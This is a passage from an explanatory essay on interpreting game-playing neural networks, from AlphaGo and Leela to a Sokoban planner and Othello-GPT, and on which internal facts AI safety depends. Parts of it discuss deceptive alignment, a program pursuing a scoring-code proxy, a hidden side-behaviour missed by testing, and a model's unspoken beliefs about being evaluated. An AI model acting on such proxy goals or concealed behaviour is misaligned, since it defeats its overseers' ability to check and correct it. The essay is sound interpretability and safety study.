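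They also knew what a good answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch various parts on or off, and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. A circuit called an adder does the addition. It is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Computer science students learn this intermediate description as undergraduates.

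Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, without player input. In one experiment, they disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether the game still produced its first picture. This is similar to ablation in a neural network. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were each necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Disabling any of the rest, about 45 per cent of the total, made no difference.

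The chip's transistors perform simple operations that any program can use. A transistor in an adder might seem specific to Donkey Kong only because the other two games don't need that part of the adder before their first picture. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might therefore conclude that it contained Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. The result was accurate for these three games under these conditions, but would probably not hold for a fourth.

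Other methods failed in similar ways. The activity of some transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the examples Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting it. Probes on neural networks can mislead in the same way. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched real signals, including the chip's clock, but this revealed little about how the chip processes instructions.

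Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have revealed more about what each one does if they had made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. They also suggest that they could have looked for adders if they had known to expect them. Researchers who study game-playing networks can already do some of this, as Jenner and colleagues did when they looked specifically for information about future moves in Leela.

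The chip is also an easier test than a trained network, because engineers designed it as a hierarchy of parts, so there was a hierarchy to find. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised in this way, and the same is true of AlphaGo's network. Even a perfect account of the chip wouldn't explain how Donkey Kong works, because the rules of the game are in its program code. Researchers already understand the layers that carry out AlphaGo's arithmetic. They lack something closer to an account of the game's code, and in a network that code takes the form of learned weights.

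### Absent, too long or not yet found

The arguments above support different conclusions about an intermediate description. There might be none, there might be one too long for people to use, or there might be a manageable one that current methods miss.

None of these writers shows that the description is absent. Kulveit says that explaining the network is extremely difficult, and when he applies the idea to disagreements about AI, he refers to the current limits of legible reasoning. Lillicrap and Kording come closest when they mention that understanding a network trained on a complex task may be impossible and suggest looking for a proof. They also give a reason to doubt that the brain has a compact intermediate description. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but each cell in a brain may be unique. If every weight in a Go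 network mattered in its own way, and no group of weights had a function that anyone could state, the network would have no compact intermediate description. The fragments found so far, such as Lc0's attention head for tracking attacks, are evidence against the most extreme version of this view, though they cover very little of any network.

Dai's objection and most of Lillicrap and Kording's argument support the view that the description is too long. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers couldn't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Even the compressed networks were not readable. This is some evidence for the view, but a count of numbers is a poor guide to the length of an explanation, because a long table of sines can contain the same information as a short formula for calculating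 them.

Jonas and Kording's experiment supports the possibility that researchers haven't found the description yet, because it shows that several respected methods can miss a description short enough to teach to undergraduates. More recent work gives some reason to think that methods are still a bottleneck. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that techniques for reverse-engineering networks work mostly on small or simplified models. It also reports that researchers have no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful or complete, so they struggle to tell an accurate account from a story people have imposed on the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that methods for explaining models have lagged behind the models' abilities, and that the gap may widen as models grow.

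Of the three possibilities, "too long" seems the most likely for a complete description of a top Go network, given how much players keep learning after they know the main principles. But the evidence is weak, because we would expect attempts to find a short description to fail in all three cases.

### Using a description that nobody can read in full

A description can be useful even if it is too long for anyone to read in full. Programmers fix a fault in the Linux kernel by searching for the relevant code and following its connections, without reading the whole kernel. People could consult a long description of a Go network in the same way, for instance to find out whether the network checks for ladders and which later calculations use the result.

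Producing the description by hand would be very expensive. The reader who doubted that anyone could trace a laptop's workings down to the logic gates also made a rough estimate that researchers had spent about ten person-years on understanding one image network, at a cost of perhaps $2.5 million, while training it cost about $50. By that estimate, understanding the network cost 50,000 times as much as training it, although later attempts should benefit from the first.

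Machines might do much of this work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing mathematical tools that, if they succeed, would describe a model's algorithms during training and flag problems such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. evhub suggested that an overseer with enough AI assistance might be able to follow concepts too alien for an unaided person. If so, networks wouldn't necessarily become harder to oversee as they surpassed human ability.

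This answers the objection about length better than the one about interactions. Whether a network checks for ladders is a fairly narrow question that a few parts of the description might settle. It is much harder to tell whether there is any position in which the network would throw away a won game, because the answer could depend on an unusual combination of parts that each look harmless. A search program would have to consider the combinations, and Dai was concerned that there are too many.

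Consulting a machine one question at a time also brings back the problem of explanations chosen after the fact. If someone asks why the network gave a position a low score, the machine might point to a weak group of stones and show how the opponent could capture it. This might convince everyone even if the group had no effect on the score. Researchers would need activation patching or a similar method to check whether it did.

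## The view that safety needs particular facts about a system's thinking, not a full account

People can look for particular facts about a network without having a full description of it, but they have to decide which facts matter. In 2017, Nate Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to point very capable AI systems at the goals people intend. In a talk at Google that year, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he said that developers most need to be able to look inside a system and check whether its targets match the ones they selected for in training.

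### Why the goal comes first

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, yet it produced people who want love, justice, good food and much else. Our ancestors who pursued these things tended to leave more descendants, but people with birth control can pursue them without having children. Soares expects training to go wrong in a similar way, by producing a system whose goal agrees with the intended one during training but departs from it in new situations.

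He also gives a reason to worry more about a system's goals than its beliefs. False beliefs usually make a system worse at achieving its goal, so it has an incentive to correct them. A wrong goal creates no such incentive and doesn't make the system less capable. Suppose a Go program's real goal were to make the scoring code report a win. In ordinary games, the code reports a win exactly when the program has won, so no amount of self-play would correct the error.

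In a footnote, Soares writes that people sometimes call this kind of checking "transparency", but that standard research on algorithmic transparency doesn't really address it. He prefers "understanding", meaning insight into what kind of cognitive work a system is doing and how that work relates to its objectives. A heat map of the stones that most influenced AlphaGo's move would count as transparency in the usual sense, but it wouldn't show what the network was using those stones to work out.

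Part of Soares's request may be nearly as demanding as Filan's request for the whole algorithm, though it sounds much more modest. Soares points out that a system with a limited overall goal can contain subprocesses that maximise something else, such as efficient use of memory. If one of them pursues its own target without limit, the overall goal may not protect against it. Developers might need to find only one part of a system to confirm that it has the intended goal, but to confirm that it has no other goal, they would have to rule one out in every part.

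### Keeping preferences apart from beliefs

Most people who work on AI safety accept the understandability principle, which is that the more you understand about what happens inside an AI, the better your chances of aligning it, or getting it to pursue the goals you intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a narrower and more controversial version. According to Arbital's *Effability principle*, your chances improve with insight into the deep structure of the AI's thinking.

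Yudkowsky's example of such an insight is expected utility, which splits a decision into a preference and a set of beliefs. For a game, the formula is:

expected utility of a move = Σ P(result | move) × U(result)

U is the value the player places on each result, and P is how likely the player thinks that result is after the move. U can stay fixed while P changes, so an AI doesn't need to be free to change its goals to cope with a changing world. An agent that reaches for some cheese and finds it too high can revise its beliefs about how to get cheese and still want the cheese. In chess, developers can ask for a system that has a known, stable preference for winning and whose beliefs about which moves win become more accurate than any human's.

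Two Go programs with the same beliefs can play differently because their preferences differ. Suppose both give move A a 90 per cent chance of winning by half a point and a 10 per cent chance of losing by 1.5 points, and give move B a 70 per cent chance of winning by 20.5 points and a 30 per cent chance of losing by 11.5. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays A, while one that maximises its average margin plays B, which gains 10.9 points on average compared with 0.3 for A. Someone who saw the first program play A without knowing its preference might wrongly conclude that it had misjudged B.

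We know AlphaGo's preference because its designers supplied it. The rules of Go determine who won each finished game, and training adjusts only the networks' estimates and move choices. In a critique of another researcher's proposal, which MIRI published in May 2018, Yudkowsky attributed AlphaGo's alignment to this "crisp formal loss function", meaning an exact measure of success that comes from outside the network. So if AlphaGo gives up 20 points to make a win safer, we know it wasn't designed to maximise points.

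The separation leaves open what the numbers inside the network represent. Suppose the value network rated quiet positions slightly too high. AlphaGo would play as if it preferred quiet games, and we couldn't tell from the network's output alone whether it had misjudged the chances of winning them or had acquired something more like a preference for them. Training on more game results should reduce the bias in either case, but outside games, developers often lack an exact measure of success to train on.

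Yudkowsky imagined a Go program made of a single network that improves its choice of move somewhat each time it processes its own internal state again. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 rounds, then lets the first continue from there, hoping that the combination will keep trying to win. But the original network may stop improving at some point, and the new system has only its own evaluation, with no outside check, to determine whether it is getting better or worse at Go.

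Arbital's article suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably end up with something like a utility function even if nobody writes one, and that its developers won't know where it is. The argument relies on theorems showing, roughly, that any strategy that doesn't needlessly defeat itself can be viewed as maximising some utility function under some consistent set of beliefs. These theorems are about behaviour, so they don't show that a network stores its preferences and beliefs in separate places, and the same choices can often fit several combinations of the two. AlphaGo's policy network can pick a strong move in one pass, but no theorem identifies which of its 13 layers, if any, contains a preference for winning.

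### Comparing behaviour with human behaviour

Yudkowsky calls the supervisability principle the main rival to his own. It holds that human behaviour is the only standard people already trust and can compare directly with an AI's output, so developers should focus on making that comparison as accurate as possible and spend less effort on internal parts they can't check in the same way. Both principles accept that developers need to understand some facts about an AI very well, but they differ on what a designer should make easiest to understand.

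The first stage of AlphaGo's training fits this rival principle. For each position, the team could compare the network's choice with a human expert's move, but they had no such reference for the activation of a particular unit in the seventh layer.

The comparison becomes less useful once a program plays better than people, because there may be no human move worth copying. Accurate imitation may also be harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky thinks it would be harder to build a program that imitates Shusaku, a great Go player of the nineteenth century, well enough to fool a scholar than to build one that beats him. AlphaGo's record is consistent with this: it beat a professional even though its policy network often failed to predict a human expert's move. (Some of these misses were unavoidable, since different experts choose different moves in the same position.)

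### Supervising the steps of reasoning

Ought (2018), a non-profit research group, wanted to supervise a system's reasoning as well as its results. Whether a system is aligned depends on the aim of its decision process, which developers don't observe in ordinary training. Ought accepted that tools for inspecting a finished network would help diagnose failures, but thought developers might be stuck with a type of system that is hard to align unless they could also use those tools in training.

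Ought studied whether people can break complex thinking into small, meaningful pieces, a question it called factored cognition. A person receives a question in a "workspace", where they can answer it, make notes or send sub-questions to other people, who work in the same way. Each person might have 15 minutes and sees only their question and the answers to their sub-questions, so everything that passes between the steps must be written down. For instance, to find out whether Black can capture a group of stones, someone might ask three others what happens after each of Black's three most obvious moves.

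In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) argued for training an AI on such records because a harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. Dewey, who was leading technical AI safety research at the funder Open Philanthropy Project, thought the steps could include rules of thumb and sanity checks as well as formal principles, and that a system could consult people when it was unsure they would approve. Ought agreed but called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour.

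Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and board member of Ought, modeled the training on AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). He proposed keeping the loop in which the network learns from its own search, but replacing the search with some other way of using the network many times, such as dividing a question into parts and answering each one. He thought tree search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned, but that letting an already well-intentioned system think for longer might make it smarter and better aligned.

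The network has to learn to predict the answers because the tree of questions soon becomes too large to work through. If the number of workspaces doubles at each level, 30 levels produce about a billion, and automating 90 per cent of them still leaves more than 100 million for people.

This reintroduces the original problem. In notes added to its talk, Ought said the trained network would copy only the tree's answers, because the tree is too large for anyone to teach the network every step. Developers might then need interpretability methods to check that the network followed the reasoning people had approved. In AlphaGo Zero, too, people can read the search but not the network.

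Yudkowsky objected to the tree itself. People who each handle a small step may have no idea what the whole is doing, so the whole may not share their good intentions. His example was a group of people who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and have to stop work when the day ends. He couldn't see how they would invent an advanced method for training neural networks unless they were carrying out a larger program that they didn't understand. Christiano replied that he thought misalignment came from particular pressures in a system, and that he hoped to combine weak systems in ways that avoided those pressures, without assuming that good parts make a good whole. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be broken up, and Christiano wanted to settle this with experiments on simple tasks.

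Ought listed hard cases for such experiments, including a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a normal reader would reach only after weeks of building up concepts and intuitions. Go players acquire much of their judgement in a similar way, over thousands of games, so a written chain of 15-minute steps might leave out the part that Kulveit called a feeling.

### Two systems that pass the same test

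A more basic weakness of supervising results is that it can't distinguish between two systems that behave alike in every situation the supervisor checks. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Testing whether the program works and how many turns it needs is easy, but it is much harder to establish that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Training that rewards solved cubes gives the same score to a program that only solves cubes and one that also sends signals.

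Soares describes a similar case in hardware, in which Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillating signal. The winning circuit used its own tracks as a radio and replayed a signal from the testing equipment, without using the chip's capacitor. Judged by its output, it was a good oscillator, but someone who looked at how it worked would have had reason to doubt that it would oscillate anywhere else.

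Christiano accepted that testing behaviour would not be enough. He wanted a more capable AI to oversee a weaker one and have some access to its thinking, perhaps through another system that shares the weaker one's weights and generates explanations. He also wanted either ways to find the situations where a system was most likely to fail, or enough understanding of its internals to see why it wouldn't. He said that if either part of the plan proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. So the leading proposal for supervision also relies on particular facts about a system's internals. Sharing weights would give the explaining system access to relevant information, but wouldn't stop it from producing a plausible explanation after the fact.

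ARC, which Christiano founded, has a research plan that includes, as an optional part, a tool for this problem that would determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered the model's unspoken beliefs about being evaluated, which suggests that researchers can sometimes learn a fact of this kind without a full account of the network. But those beliefs were about the model's situation at the time, and a goal that has no effect until circumstances change could be much harder to find.

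### Relying on ideas nobody has yet

The effability principle has a different problem. Yudkowsky thinks that if there are other insights as important as expected utility, lacking them might doom attempts to align AI. He also expects that researchers would have to find them one after another, which would take a long time even with many people. But he can't say what they are, so it is hard to judge whether they exist or how much they would help.

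*MIRI's Approach* uses probability theory to show what such an idea can do. Without it, engineers could probably have got quite far with improvised substitutes, but they wouldn't have known to check whether a system starts out giving any possibility zero probability, which would prevent it from ever learning that the possibility is true. A related problem is that AlphaGo Zero's search may barely examine a good move if the network gives it almost zero probability, because the move then gets almost no exploration bonus. Anyone who knows about this problem can check for it without understanding the rest of the network.

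Dewey doubted that MIRI's research would produce ideas as useful as this. MIRI was trying to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, and he had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Even if the work reached maturity, he put the chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 10 per cent. He thought researchers might succeed by other means, especially by training systems on human reasoning.

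Soares replied that general theory helps engineers avoid early choices that look minor but cause trouble for decades. He compared these to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision still causes security flaws. This is a good reason to want theory early, but it doesn't show that MIRI was developing the right theory.

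Earlier attempts are also discouraging. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* acknowledges that the field once tried and failed to develop a working theory of cognition. It credits people who study the insides of current networks with contributing to the foundation of a future science of artificial minds.

MIRI's leaders still think such a science is possible. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence has a structure people can discover. It points out that much the same genes produced brains able to chip stone handaxes and brains able to design nuclear reactors, which suggests that very different abilities share a common pattern. It also cites some people with amnesia who repeat the same joke word for word, which suggests that a stable calculation produces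 it. The article describes a gap in the study of people much like the one in AlphaGo. Scientists know a lot about single neurons, and anyone can explain that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice, but an enormous amount of knowledge between those two levels is missing.

These arguments make it likely that intelligence in general has something to discover, but they are weaker evidence about any particular network, as the article acknowledges. It describes Deep Blue as fully understood because people wrote its code, but says that ChatGPT may have no description that is both complete and short, since the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places. A theory of intelligence might therefore help people design a new system with a goal they can locate, without helping them find the goal in an existing network.

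## Do game-playing networks contain planning algorithms that can be written down?

Filan thought that networks that plan were likely to contain crisp algorithms. Researchers have since written down a large part of a planning algorithm for a small Sokoban network. In chess, they have good evidence that a network uses information about future moves, but no account of the whole calculation. In Othello, they found a large number of local rules that compute something a short program could compute.

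### A network that behaves as if it plans

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network to play by trial and error on levels with four boxes. They gave it no search code or simulator for trying out moves, and they didn't design its layers to imitate a planning method. It still solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set, while three networks with a planning method built into their structure solved between 56 and 84 per cent.

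The network is recurrent, so it keeps activations from one move to the next. It has three main layers and runs through them three times before each move. Guez and colleagues could therefore give it extra time to compute by making the player stand still at the start of a level. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the extra time.

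Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar levels, learn from fairly few examples and perform better with extra time, and their network did all of this. But a set of heuristics that became more accurate with each repetition might do the same, so these results don't show that the network contains a plan.

### Reading the plan and changing it

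In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself. They guessed that the network would store it square by square, so they trained probes to predict the direction from which the player will next enter each square and the direction in which the next box will leave it. For many squares the correct answer to both is "never". Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and received only the activations for one square, but it did far better than a similar probe that received the board.

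When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one. If the player stood still for five steps, the arrows more closely matched what it eventually did.

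To test whether the network used these arrows, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. The network normally chooses the short path. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short path, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push the box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Adding random patterns of similar size had the same effect in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts. The edits were less reliable in the first layer, where they redirected the box 56.2 per cent of the time.

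Those levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a network of the same design on standard hard levels. Their probe predicted the direction of a box push 50 moves ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Editing a box's stored direction changed the actual push as intended in 49 per cent of cases. Many of the failed edits would have got the box stuck. When the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. On the same measure, edits to the player's direction worked in only 20.7 per cent of cases, even though a probe could read that direction fairly well.

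The 2024 study also explained why thinking time helps. The player sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, although every step carries a small penalty. The stored plan is worse than usual when these circles begin and improves faster than usual while they last. Giving the network six thinking steps before its first move in a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. The network had apparently learned to use extra moves to gain time to finish its plan.

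Taufeeque and colleagues were less sure that the network searches, meaning that it generates several plans, estimates how good each one is and chooses the best. They found no stored estimate of each plan's value. The thinking time the network needed for a level also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a plan without comparing complete alternatives.

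### The algorithm, step by step

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) was much more detailed than the previous study because it examined the weights as well as the activations. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for every square of the board. The team found that many channels, which it calls path channels, stand for a direction. If a "push right" channel is highly active at some square, the network will push a box that reaches that square to the right.

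Suppose a box has to go down two squares and then right two. The network stores this plan as high activations in a "down" channel, at the box's square and the one below it, and in a "right" channel, at the square where the box turns and the one after it. Some of these path channels mainly cover the next ten moves, and others cover roughly the next 10 to 50. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push until the first box has passed, and the activation then moves to a short-term channel.

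The network builds the plan with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies the same way at every square. Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the player, and activate the path channels next to them. Others, which the team calls plan extension kernels, lengthen the route. One kernel extends a "down" route forward from the box by one square, and a mirror-image kernel extends it backward from the target. Turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "down" to "right". The straight kernels have larger weights than the turning ones, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Each layer can extend a route by about one square, and the network does nine layers of this computation before every move.

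Other weights stop the kernels from extending routes through walls by putting negative values into the path channels at obstacles. Similar negative values stop a route from running past its target. When a route hits a wall, the negative value spreads back along the route through the same kernels that built it, weakening it until a different branch can replace it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation on positions from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. They changed the negative value to a positive one. This stopped the plan from fading in 85 per cent of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 49 per cent of cases in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

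One of those uses is choosing between routes. If two short-term channels propose different directions for the same square, each reduces the other's activation, and the stronger one soon shuts the other off. When the team removed the connections between the competing channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

When the network makes a move, a few channels pick out the direction stored at the player's square and pass it to the output. Kernels then detect the new positions of the player and any box that moved, and cancel the part of the plan that the network has just carried out.

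### How much of the Sokoban network this explains

Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan. Another eight mark targets and other objects, eight select the next move, and 21 have no label. To test how much the plan channels matter, the team erased what those channels had carried over from the previous step. This reduced the number of medium-difficulty levels the network solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

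Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing through probes. The success rate rose from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent for box movements, and from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent for the player's movements. The team attributes this to the probes relying partly on channels that correlated with the plan but didn't control it.

Coverage looks lower when measured by the number of weights, but that measure may be misleading. About 800,000 of the network's 1.29 million weights are in the final part, which converts the channels into a move. A probe with 135 adjustable numbers, used in place of that part, predicts the network's next move 77.9 per cent of the time, so most of the weights do something that is fairly easy to approximate.

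The best evidence that the team understood the network is that they could repair it. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards and failed on long zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16. On large boards, the team saw that activations in the path channels faded as a route got longer. They multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. But with larger multipliers, the network could get stuck on a wrong route and lose the ability to backtrack.

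The team found no sign that the path channels store a lower value for longer routes, even though training penalised every step. Instead, the network seemed to select whichever route connected first, which is usually the shorter one because routes grow at a steady rate. To check this, the team gave the network two partly built routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. As predicted, it selected the longer one. This is a small, harmless example of the mismatch between learned and intended goals that Soares warned about.

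The same mechanisms appeared in four more networks that the team trained from different random starting weights. In Sokoban, at least, the main parts of the algorithm don't depend on Hobson's random seed.

The account still leaves some behaviour unexplained. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, and the team can't say how or when it decides to switch. Moving the player or changing an obstacle slightly can also alter which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason. Anyone using this account would have to fill those gaps to pass Filan's rewriting test.

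Whether the algorithm counts as search now seems mostly a matter of definition. The network selects among several partial routes by the strength of their activations, which is a kind of comparison, but it does this square by square and has no separate score for each complete plan. These details matter much more than the label to someone who wants to predict or repair the network.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

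Planning is harder in chess than in Sokoban because an opponent chooses every other move. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied has 109 million weights, far more than the Sokoban network. Without tree search, it has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead would be most useful, since they didn't claim that Leela does it in every position. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In 83 per cent of these, compared with 47 per cent before the filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The evidence for look-ahead is weaker in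 puzzles without this feature, so the averages below probably overstate its role in ordinary chess.

The first experiment used activation patching on one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect, lowering the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. (Log odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A fall of 1.88 takes a probability of 50 per cent down to 13 per cent.) The largest effect in each puzzle from patching any one of 61 other squares averaged 0.55, which would take 50 per cent down to 37 per cent.

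The information on that square must reach the part of the network that chooses the first move. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head, L12H12, that seems to carry it. For each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, an attention head computes a number that controls how much information passes from one square to the other. In nearly 30 per cent of puzzles, the largest number in L12H12 was the one for passing information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square.

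They then set that one number to zero. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the other 4,095 numbers in the head to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention numbers for each position, so it is hard to explain why changing just one would have such a large effect unless the link between the two moves matters. In most puzzles, though, removing the number had a smaller effect, and other parts of the network may serve the same function.

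Other heads seem to help compute the effects of a future move. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 of the 360 heads whose attention roughly follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move would put a rook on h4, the rook heads could pass on information about what the rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's landing square in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. In 60 per cent of the puzzles tested, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other types of piece made little difference.

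The probe that predicted Leela's third move with 92 per cent accuracy copies the structure of L12H12. It compares the activations for two squares at a time. Apart from a constant, the score for a square y is:

score(y) = (U · h<sub>y</sub>) · (V · h<sub>1</sub>)

Here h<sub>1</sub> is the list of activations for the square where the first move lands, and h<sub>y</sub> is the list for square y. The probe learns U and V, two tables of numbers that pick out which parts of each list to compare. It predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece will come from. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the landing-square probe was right only 15 per cent of the time, so it wasn't just solving the puzzles itself.

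In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz extended these tests to longer lines. Probes still found some information about the seventh move, though with low accuracy. The attention head L12H12 also passes information back from the fifth move. Its behaviour depends less on how far ahead a move is than on the pattern of landing squares. It responds most strongly when two moves in a row land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere, whether these are moves one to three or moves three to five. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several depths, as a planning algorithm might.

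Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz chose 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about half each. Patching the square where the third move of one line would land often made Leela more likely to start the other line. We would expect this if later moves in both lines affect which one Leela chooses.

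Cruz couldn't determine whether all this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had seen thousands of sacrifices might learn to connect a capture on one square with a checkmate on another, without working through the moves between them. The experiment with the piece-movement heads is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because it suggests that Leela uses the moves a piece could make from its future square. But nobody has shown how Leela selects moves to consider or chooses one, as the plan extension kernels show for Sokoban. Even a correct look-ahead calculation doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers before discarding the solution.

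### Othello-GPT and the case for heuristics

The main evidence for the opposing view, that networks are collections of heuristics, comes from Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict which moves are legal next in the board game Othello, not to win. It has eight layers and 25 million weights, and was trained on lists of random legal moves. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model receives only the list of moves, so it has to compute the board position from them.

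There is good evidence that the Othello model represents the board internally. A linear probe can read from the sixth layer whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move, or belongs to the opponent. If researchers edit the activations so that the probe gives a different position, the model predicts moves that are legal in the new position. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board, with accuracy of up to 99 per cent on their test.

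*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on research from the summer of 2024, examines how the model works out the state of the board. For example, the model's first two layers seem to follow the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, they should raise the estimated probability that B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 already belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct it. The model's estimate of who owns a square often rises and falls several times across the layers, which fits the idea that many unreliable rules are raising and lowering it.

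The researchers then examined how the model gets from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and they found 610 neurons that each detect one or more patterns for a single move almost perfectly. In three of the middle layers, the neurons that respond to single moves cover 75.2 per cent of the patterns. Coverage rises to 90.6 per cent with all neurons included and a looser standard of accuracy.

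However, the neurons that cover these patterns account for only part of the model's behaviour. When the researchers switched off the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding legal move fell by an average of only 1.5 per cent, presumably because other neurons support the same moves. Switching off pattern neurons in the last layer raised the probability by an average of 15 per cent, so those neurons normally make legal moves less likely. The researchers suggest that this helps the model spread its predictions evenly over all the legal moves, which it was rewarded for in training because the games were random.

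Their best guess was that Othello-GPT uses only a collection of independent heuristics, although they couldn't rule out that it also uses a short algorithm. That would help explain why the model's top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 moves, a mistake that a simple hand-written program would never make.

Readers of the report questioned whether local rules and algorithms are mutually exclusive. One pointed out that a fast circuit for adding numbers also looks like a mass of unrelated local operations, because it does everything at once. If a short recipe can generate the whole list of operations, the list may still be an algorithm. Othello's patterns can be generated by listing every combination of a square, a direction and a number of discs to flip, then keeping the 1,036 that fit on the board. A follow-up project, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, similarly describes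 rules for the discs' colours by square, direction and number of discs that have to flip.

Although there is a short recipe for the patterns, nobody has found a simple principle that explains which patterns each neuron groups together or how strongly each neuron affects the output. The model may use these patterns because a game lasts up to 60 moves, and updating the board one move at a time would take far more steps than its eight layers allow. The Sokoban network, by contrast, can spread its work over many repetitions of the same layers.

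The Sokoban network is convolutional and applies the same kernel at every square, so a rule about moving right needs only one description. Othello-GPT has separate neurons for separate squares, so it may learn the same rule dozens of times with slight variations. The type of network could therefore explain part of the contrast between a neat algorithm and a bag of heuristics. If so, KataGo's change from convolutional networks to transformers might make its computation harder to describe, even if what it has learned about Go stays the same.

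### What would settle the question for Go

The three networks differ in almost everything that might affect the answer.

| Network | Weights | Strength of play | What researchers can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | 1.29 million | Networks of this design solve up to 99% of the easiest levels | 75 of 96 channels have a label, and the main steps of planning are known |
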